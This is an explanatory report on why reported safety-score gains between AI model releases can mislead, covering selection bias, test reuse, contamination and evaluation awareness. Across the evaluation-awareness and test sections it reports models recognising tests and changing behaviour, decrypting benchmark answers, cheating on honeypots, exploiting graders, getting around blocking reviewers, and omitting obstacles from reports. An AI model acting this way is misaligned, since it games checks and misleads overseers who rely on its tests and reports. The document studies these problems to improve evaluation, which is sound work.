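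Removing prompts from a benchmark can create an apparent gain even when every removed prompt is faulty. In an invented example, two models each fail 30 of 1,000 prompts. Six of each model's failures come from faulty prompts, and three of those prompts are the same for both models. The team reviews only the new model's failures and removes its six faulty prompts. The new model now has 24 failures in 994 prompts, while the old one has 27 because it had failed only three of the removed prompts. This makes the new model appear 0.3 percentage points safer. Reviewing both models' failures, without knowing which model produced them, would avoid this.

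Most of these decisions are a necessary part of ordinary engineering, but a decision is selection if it would have been different had the results gone the other way. An example would be choosing a reasoning effort setting because it showed the biggest gain. OpenAI instead tests at the lowest reasoning effort because most usage is at that setting, a reason that doesn't depend on the scores.

The same problem can arise even if a team runs only one analysis. The team may choose that analysis after looking at the data, and would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this "the garden of forking paths" in 2013.

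### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength, so that a model with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b). A 50-point lead on the leaderboard means winning about 57% of the votes between the two models.

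In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

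The researchers' estimates of the effect are less reliable than their count of variants. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily.

In a real experiment, the researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

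Arena replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlap, which is true. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point difference has a p-value of about 0.27. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

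Arena's better argument is that users keep voting after the developer has made its choice. Arena estimates that choosing the best result gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. This is right in principle, because if early and late votes count equally, doubling the number of votes halves the bias. The ranking is therefore least reliable just after release, when it attracts the most attention.

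The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues argue that access was unequal in practice. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%.

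To measure how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. The version trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. The version with 70% won 49.9%, though its score on the knowledge test MMLU was slightly lower. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a language-model judge and isn't the live leaderboard, so the gain there may not be the same size.

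Singh and colleagues called for the leaderboard to publish the score of every variant tested and to cap private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Arena's preliminary plans included neither measure, but Arena said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and mark retired models more clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. If 2,000 earlier votes still count, the new votes would only halve the bias. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later published their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

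Chatbot Arena measures which responses people prefer, and a model can win votes without being safe. The selection effect has a close parallel in most safety tests, though the disputes about vote shares do not. The effect may last longer in safety tests, because a safety benchmark is usually a fixed set of prompts and no new votes arrive to average out the luck in the winning score. Outsiders also can't count the variants tested inside a company, as they could on a public website.

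### How repeated feedback leaks the test

Choosing once among finished checkpoints is the simplest case. More often, a team tests a model, changes it in response to the score and tests it again on the same prompts. The team learns a little about the test's prompts from each score, so later versions can come to fit those particular prompts, even if nobody on the team ever sees them.

Blum and Hardt's work on machine-learning competitions shows how much choosing the best results can inflate a score. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no method can truly be right more than half the time. A contestant submits 400 sets of random guesses, keeps the 200 or so that scored above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of those sets was slightly lucky, and the vote combines their luck. The final submission scores about 57% on this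 test but would still score about 50% on new questions.

Hardt's later *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains why ordinary confidence intervals fail here. They are valid only if the model is independent of the test data, and feedback from test scores makes the model depend on that data.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed limiting the leak by releasing less information. Their Ladder mechanism stores the best score so far. If a new model beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the mechanism releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the stored score.

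Suppose the margin is 1 point and the record is 96%. If a model scores 96.7%, the mechanism reports "96%", and the developer can't tell whether the model did slightly better than the record or much worse. If a model scores 97.2%, the mechanism reports a new record of 97%. Starting from 96%, it can report at most three more records, however many models the developer submits.

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, k. For a test with n items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed, so the protection had little downside there.

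*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that a more aggressive strategy could still overfit badly on small test sets, because the Ladder reveals the best model's score. The paper recommends releasing an estimate from resampled data instead.

The Ladder also assumes a single ranking, a weakness that matters more for safety reports. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests that report several criteria, which users can weight as they like. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions return useful information. In the worst case, the required test size again grows with √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k.

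Allouah and Duchi simulated deliberate gaming on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They counted how often the final system ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the leaderboard released only new overall records, and in 95.2% when it released the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. A safety report with a dozen categories gives the second kind of feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development, without deliberate gaming.

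### How much harm has reuse done?

Reusing a test set has often done less damage than the theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other. But Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop, and that the models' ranking stayed the same. Another 2019 study, of more than 100 competitions, also found little serious overfitting.

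Fregonara and colleagues then measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. They compared choosing the training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark. But in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the image benchmarks, both methods chose the same settings more than 40% of the time. They conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if every model in the comparison gets the same treatment.

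A comparison between releases often doesn't meet that condition, because the developer tunes the new model while the old one stays fixed. The gains may also be smaller than the variation between runs, in which case inflation as large as that variation could account for all of them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that whether language-model research agents overfit depends on what they can see and what they are told to do. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude developed models for eight tasks, including language modelling. Agents that were told only whether each attempt had beaten their own record, which is one bit of feedback, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out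 score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

One-bit feedback also allows a guarantee that holds even though the test is reused. With 5,000 test items, 50 attempts and at most seven records, the margin of error is ±2.4 points for the first record and ±4.7 for the seventh. These are worst-case bounds, and Bertran and colleagues give a tighter one for classification. Still, a developer would need a much larger test to prove a two-point gain this way.

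### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is for the team to report how many variants it tried, so that readers can use the table above to estimate how much choosing the best one inflated the result. Even a rough count helps, though the count can be hard to define because 50 nearly identical checkpoints offer much less choice than 50 different ones.

The team can also widen the interval. For the best of ten checkpoints, a Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 standard errors with 2.81, which widens the margin on 1,000 prompts from ±1.1 to ±1.5 points. The interval then contains the true score at least 95% of the time, as far as the bell-curve approximation holds. Its centre is still too high, but the method of Xu and colleagues corrects that.

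Testing the chosen model on new prompts removes the selection bias. If new prompts are too expensive, the developer can split the existing ones. For example, with 1,000 prompts and ten equally good checkpoints, choosing a checkpoint on 500 prompts and reporting its score on the other 500 raises the standard error from 0.54 to 0.76 points. Using all 1,000 for both steps gives a typical error of about 0.89 points once the selection bias is included, so splitting is more accurate here as well as unbiased. The developer also has to test the old model on the same fresh prompts. If the developer rejects the chosen model because of its result on those prompts and tries another on them, the selection bias returns.

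Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, extend this idea to searches over many prompts or program settings. Their method, SIREN, fixes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two. In each split, it uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score them. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using SIREN changed some conclusions about whether tuning had beaten the default settings.

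However, the weights in their main experiments favour the top-scoring candidate only slightly. A candidate that scores 10 points higher gets about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and may be lower than the result for the single candidate that a developer would release.

*Pre-registration* settles the choices that a fresh test leaves open. Before running the test, the team writes down the checkpoint, judge, settings, comparison model, main benchmark and rule for excluding prompts. This reduces flexibility, but if a judge turns out to be broken or a benchmark badly configured, the team can still depart from the plan as long as it reports the departure and, where possible, both results. Someone other than the developer should hold a dated copy of the plan, so that outsiders have a reason to believe it was written before the test.

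In the SafeStart study, Potraghloo and colleagues used both remedies on a safety test by fixing their analysis in advance and running it on new harmful requests.

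## Could the gain come from fitting or recognising the test?

Fixing the analysis in advance and testing on fresh prompts removes the luck introduced by choosing among results. But a gain can be real on the test and much smaller, or absent, in the situations the test is meant to represent. Confidence intervals don't account for this because they cover only sampling noise.

Suppose an old model and a new one both fail on 4% of some kind of harmful request. The developer tests both on a benchmark of 10,000 such requests. Half of them were in the new model's training data, along with acceptable responses, and the new model passes all of that half. Its measured failure rate is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 4% = 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. The old model's interval is 3.6% to 4.4%. The gain is highly statistically significant, but users will see as many failures as before.

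A score can rise without a matching improvement in safety for at least four reasons:

- The test's own prompts are in the training data.
- The developer trained the model on other prompts in the same style.
- The benchmark rewards general capability, so any more capable model scores higher.
- The model recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use.

### Test prompts in the training data

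Researchers call this *contamination*, and it often happens by accident, because developers train models on web text that includes benchmarks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, leaking through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. A model with a search tool can find these answers during the test, even if it never trained on them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers.

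Safety tests are in one respect easier to contaminate than knowledge tests, because on many of them the right response to nearly every prompt is a refusal. Training a model on the prompts paired with refusals is enough for it to score well, whereas on a knowledge test it would have to learn a different answer to each question.

Test builders often add a *canary string*, a unique run of characters, to their files so that developers can filter them out of the training data. The filter misses paraphrases, translations and any copy without the string. A better check is to write new prompts by the same method and run both models on the original and new sets. In the example, if contamination explained the whole gain, the old model would fail 4% of both sets, while the new model would fail 2% of the original prompts and 4% of the new ones. Detecting the gap between 2% and 4% takes about 1,140 prompts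 in each set, by the sample-size formula for unpaired tests, so a check with 100 new prompts can't rule out contamination.

### Training on prompts that resemble the test

A developer can still fit a benchmark after filtering its exact prompts out of the training data, by training on thousands of similar ones. Suppose that a benchmark contains only blunt, one-line requests in English, which make up a tenth of the harmful requests that users send, and that training on similar requests cuts the failure rate on them from 4% to 1%. If the failure rate on all other harmful requests stays at 4%, the overall rate falls only to 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.7%, a drop of 0.3 percentage points compared with 3 on the benchmark.

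A held-out test guards against this because neither its prompts nor the method that produced them was used to train or choose the model.

Some of the tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra are not held out in this sense. OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red to measure Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injections. On that test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On the attacks Gray Swan selected, the attack success rate over 15 attempts fell by a factor of only about three. Converting the Gray Swan results to single attempts, assuming all scenarios are equally difficult, makes the factor only slightly larger.

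Astra's smaller gain on Gray Swan's outside test could mean that part of its improvement is specific to GPT-Red's attacks, but the two sets of attacks may also differ in difficulty. Both tests show an improvement, and Gray Swan's is the better guide to how Astra would handle attacks that OpenAI didn't write.

### Astra's held-out attacker

OpenAI took more care with its test of known jailbreaks, the fixed set of adversarial prompts on which Astra scored between 91.5% and 98.3%. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of those in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

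Astra's lowest score, 91.5%, was on cybersecurity, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.0%. OpenAI's intervals for the older models imply about 350 prompts in this category. With that many prompts, the intervals are roughly 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for Sol.

However, OpenAI reports one score per category and doesn't separate the two halves. The overall scores still put limits on the held-out results. If Astra failed 8.5% of the prompts in a category and every failure was in the held-out half, it failed 17% of that half and passed 83%. If Sol passed 5.8% of the prompts and every pass was in the held-out half, it passed 11.6% of that half. The table assumes these extremes, and uses Astra's lowest score for every category:

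| Category | Sol, all prompts | Sol, held-out half, at most | Astra's gain on the held-out half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 11.6% | 71 points |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 20.6% | 62 points |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 43.2% | 40 points |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 96.6% | No gain guaranteed |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 100% | No gain guaranteed |

Astra therefore improved greatly in three categories against an attacker it had not trained on, no matter how the failures were divided. It probably improved greatly in the other two as well, but OpenAI would have to publish the separate scores to show this.

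However, OpenAI chose the held-out attacker, which may attack in some of the same ways as the attackers used in training. OpenAI also reports results against attackers that hold longer conversations and adjust to the model's replies. It kept these out of training too, and describes them as "quite different" from the training attackers. Astra did better against them than earlier models did.

### Tests built after training

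A developer can rule out training on a test by building the test after training ends. OpenAI did this for two of Astra's alignment tests, which measure whether the model respects restrictions while doing office work.

In one test, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an action, and the model fails if it retries something similar or gets around the reviewer. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of runs, so it must have had at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many runs and they were independent, its failure rate is below about 1%. In the other test, the model hits a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A difference that large would be significant with only about ten independent runs per model.

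The honeypot test, on which Astra made no attacks, is less clear-cut. OpenAI says it built no honeypot training environments to target the test, but Astra's training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. That doesn't invalidate the test, because a developer should train for good behaviour in general, and a test in an unfamiliar setting shows whether the training carries over.

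Building a test after a model has finished training guards against fitting to the test only for that model. Once OpenAI has studied Astra's failures on the test with access errors, it can train the next model on similar situations. The same test would then provide much weaker evidence about the next model.

### Retesting after a fix

An outside test can lose its independence even faster, as happened before the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes its tests of the model in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One benchmark measures whether an agent will help evade the safety screening of DNA orders. OpenAI's system-level classifiers are separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. SecureBio tested an early variant with them switched off, so the results show what the model itself refuses.

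The variant refused 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models in the same configuration had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio notes that such help could still transfer to harmful inputs. SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October 2026. A week later, OpenAI supplied updated configurations, and with the classifiers off, the new variant refused every request on the benchmark. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

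Noise can't explain a rise in the refusal rate from 2.1% to 100%. A rate of 2.1% implies at least 47 responses, and 47 refusals out of 47 would put the rate at which the updated variant complies with such requests below about 6%. The retest therefore shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had reported.

It can't show how far the fix extends, because OpenAI knew which kind of request had failed. At least three explanations fit a perfect score on the retest, and they differ only on requests that the benchmark doesn't contain:

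| Refusal rates (invented) | Same benchmark | New requests for the same task | Related dangerous tasks | Harmless biology requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fix | 100% | 60% | 5% | 1% |
| General fix | 100% | 99% | 95% | 2% |
| Refusing more of everything | 100% | 99% | 95% | 40% |

To tell these apart, SecureBio would need requests that OpenAI had no reason to expect. Its BioTIER benchmark, which has both hazardous and harmless biology questions, is suitable for this. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the benchmark's detailed list of topics revealed specific gaps in models' safeguards, and SecureBio says the list makes it quick to build a targeted test for each gap. The test would need both kinds of question, because the models that were safest on the hazardous ones also did somewhat worse on the harmless ones.

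System-level filters blocked the task throughout the assessment for every variant with production safeguards, so the low refusal rate doesn't mean the public could have obtained this help. The model's own refusals still matter as a second layer, since attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. The model also kept the underlying ability. A variant without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, close to the 72.8% scored by the equivalent variant of GPT-6 Astra.

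### Gains that follow general capability

A score can also rise on a test that is new to the model, because the test partly measures how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the scores of dozens of models on standard capability benchmarks. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so a single weighted sum of the scores captures most of the differences between models. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the weights, and the resulting capability score accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability, using Spearman's correlation:

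1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of the ranks differ by one, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. With a correlation this high, a more capable model will usually score better on the safety benchmark, whether or not anyone worked on its safety.

Many safety benchmarks had high correlations, including TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. WMDP, which rewards a lack of dangerous knowledge, had a strongly negative correlation.

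The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject of the test. The Brier score closely followed capability but calibration error mostly did not, though both are common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Calibration error compares stated confidence with the actual share of right answers.

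A small example shows why. One model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both have a calibration error of zero, because their confidence is exactly right. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are

- 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the weaker model
- 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the stronger one.

A developer could report the fall from 0.24 to 0.09 as an improvement in honesty about uncertainty, when the model had only become better at answering questions.

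A gain in safety can be real even if it comes from greater capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users are safer, whatever the cause. The correlations are evidence about whether a developer's safety work deserves the credit and whether the benchmark measures anything that a capability score doesn't, but they don't show that the improvement is worthless.

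Correlations across models also can't identify causes. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a high correlation between capability and safety scores even if capability didn't improve safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

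The later studies by Ai2 and by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues support the general concern. Both found that safety benchmarks measure several traits, so how much "safety" follows capability depends on which trait is measured.

A developer can adjust for capability by comparing a new model's safety score with the score that its capability predicts. Suppose that, among earlier models, each extra 10 points of capability came with 3 points on a safety benchmark. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 4 of safety, 1 point of the safety gain is more than expected. The standard error of that extra point includes the uncertainty about the earlier trend, so a small excess will rarely be statistically significant.

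### How often do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is a problem even for a perfectly held-out test. If the model then behaves differently, its score measures only its behaviour in tests. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, the results can be treated much like those of a contaminated test.

Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

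This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice by the model.

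| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Apollo's, which count any expression of awareness, whether or not it affected what the model did.

The rise in models' awareness of being tested may be hard to prevent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that showed awareness, but awareness still increased during a short training run. The speaker expects the same for any developer that trains models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

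### How much does awareness change the score?

The share of transcripts that show awareness of being tested doesn't measure how much the safety score depends on that awareness. cheema argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether awareness raises or lowers the score, or by how much.

A model that recognises a test might behave better because it suspects that someone is checking, or worse because it thinks no real person can be harmed. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in OpenAI's card that models from other developers, in earlier security incidents, wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their assignment.

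The size matters when comparing releases. Suppose that two models both fail 5% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 1% when they do. If recognition rises from 32% to 43%, the measured failure rate falls from

0.68 × 5% + 0.32 × 1% = 3.7% to 0.57 × 5% + 0.43 × 1% = 3.3%.

The new model appears 0.4 points safer although nothing else has changed. The same rise in recognition would produce a two-point gain only if recognising the test lowered the failure rate by about 18 points (2 / 0.11).

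In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concedes part of the criticism. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence about alignment, and that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. These concessions address how common test awareness is but don't estimate its effect on the score.

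OpenAI tried once to estimate the effect, in its simulated coding work. Across 54,218 tasks, an automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. If both models misbehaved at the same rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.02% of the time. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, so awareness might have produced the gain. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

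This is good evidence that expressed awareness of being tested doesn't explain the gain. Unexpressed awareness might, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what its written reasoning contains.

### Changing awareness on purpose

An experiment can also change how strongly the model believes it is in a test, most easily by telling it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice added a line to the prompt of a honeypot test saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

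*Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The 27-point effect is therefore a rare measurement of how awareness affects the model that the 43% figure describes.

It also casts doubt on the apparent fall in cheating from 57% to 34%. Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised the test in 43% of the runs without the extra line and cheated in 7% of those. To reach 34% overall, it would have had to cheat in (34% − 0.43 × 7%) / 0.57 = 54% of the others, close to Fable 5.1's 57%. The 43% comes from Anthropic's audits rather than this honeypot, so the calculation shows only that recognising the test could account for nearly all of the gain.

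peralice calls the results very tentative. The work took a couple of days, covered one environment, and used the change of wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. A second observation points the same way, though. On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it still exploited a flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

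Telling a model about a test raises its awareness of being tested, but safety evaluators mostly want to know how it behaves without that awareness. Researchers can lower awareness by *steering*, which means finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then weakening it while the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (NeurIPS 2025) used steering to both raise and lower awareness in several open-weight models. Awareness significantly changed their behaviour on safety tasks, but the effect differed between models, so an evaluator can't use the effect measured on one model to correct another's score.

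Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested, and the model showed moderate increases in deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. However, steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to awareness. As a control, Anthropic suppressed patterns that should have had no meaning, and one of them reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as the patterns linked to awareness did.

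To check a claimed gain, a developer could test the old and new models normally, with awareness of the test suppressed, and, as a control, with a meaningless pattern suppressed. Suppose the failure rate falls from 4% to 2% in the normal test and by about the same amount in the control, but only from 4.5% to 4.2% with awareness suppressed. Most of the two-point gain would then depend on the new model recognising the test.

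## What do developers and outside evaluators report, and what is asked of them?

Outsiders can rarely suppress a model's awareness of being tested, because that takes access to its internal activity. They mostly have to judge a claimed gain from what the developer publishes. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives advice on what developers should publish and concedes that calling a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built".

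According to Ryan (2026), in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's first three recommendations are that developers define what they want to measure before testing, check automatic graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell improvements from noise. Anthropic also asks them to document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

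### Following the advice

Anthropic already does some of this. It warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people in a crisis. It recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included separate tests for the two.

Other recommendations create new statistical problems. Anthropic wants more tests to use whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. The failure rate therefore rises with the length of the conversation. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing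 at each turn, it fails 4.9% of five-turn conversations and 18.2% of twenty-turn ones. A developer who shortened the conversations between releases would report a large gain even if the model hadn't changed.

In these tests, a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each reply, so the same scenario can develop differently each time. This is more realistic than a fixed script but harder to reproduce. Another team would need to know which model played the user, what instructions it had and how many turns it was allowed. Even then, it could expect to match the original score only within a margin of error.

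A high rate of agreement with human reviewers also doesn't show that a judge can detect harmful responses. If 3% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels every response safe will agree with perfect human reviewers 97% of the time. The developer should report what share of the harmful responses the judge flags, what share of the safe ones it flags, and how many responses people reviewed.

Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular intervention changed its behaviour. A comparison of two releases is usually observational, because the releases differ in many ways. It may show that the new model fails less often, but to credit a new safety-training method, evaluators need to compare two versions that differ only in that method.

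Changes that make testing safer can also make scores harder to compare. After its own security incidents, Anthropic hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. An agent that can't reach the internet has fewer ways to misbehave, so a score from the hardened environment isn't comparable with an older one, and evaluators need to rerun the old model in the new environment.

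### "Slightly", "considerably" and "similarly"

Anthropic publishes summaries of its safety results on its Transparency Hub. One summary compares how Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, handle political topics through the API (the interface for other companies' software) and on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai. The last column gives the estimated number of prompts per model needed for each change to be statistically significant in an unpaired test, assuming each figure is a share of independent prompts.

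| Measure | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic's description | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness, API | 86.2% | 97.9% | "substantially more" | 40 |
| Even-handedness, claude.ai | 95.7% | 99.0% | "substantially more" | 180 |
| Acknowledging other views, API | 45.7% | 41.4% | "slightly less often" | 1,020 |
| Acknowledging other views, claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% | "considerably more often" | 350 |

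If each test had 500 prompts, the three gains would be statistically significant and the decline would not. Anthropic calls the results on acknowledging other views "mixed", but at that sample size they would be one clear gain and one decline that could be noise. With 2,000 prompts, the decline would also be significant, and "mixed" would be accurate. Anthropic's adjectives describe the size of each change, but readers also need the number of prompts or a confidence interval to know how far to trust it.

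The table also supports Anthropic's advice to document settings. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views 18.8 points more often on claude.ai, where it has standing instructions to engage even-handedly, than through the API. This gap is more than twice the largest difference between the two models on this measure.

OpenAI's wording for its November release is also hard to interpret without numbers. In the system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI writes that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations", but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. As with "no significant regression", how large a difference "similarly" rules out depends on the size of each test.

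thezvi draws a more pessimistic conclusion. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. OpenAI did find more evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. But his argument depends on awareness making models look safer than they are, and OpenAI has some evidence of the opposite.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of how often models respect warnings. Models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about how they will be graded or monitored, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse on that behaviour. This may not hold for other kinds of misbehaviour, but it means nobody can assume whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is in real use.

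OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank models correctly and still give the wrong size for a gain. In an invented example, an older model ignores warnings in 10% of test cases and 4% of real ones, while a newer model ignores them in 5% and 2%. The newer model is safer in both settings, but the gain is five percentage points on the test and two in real use.

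OpenAI describes its tests as proxies for this reason, and warned in August that its error rates don't represent average traffic. It supplements fixed tests with observations from training and real use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The observations from training help OpenAI decide whether to continue or modify a run, and once used this way, they are no longer an independent check on the finished model.

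### Which version, at which setting?

A system card can contain results from several versions of a model. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5 from different stages of training. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities included the scores of every snapshot, and many of those tests measured the highest-scoring snapshot.

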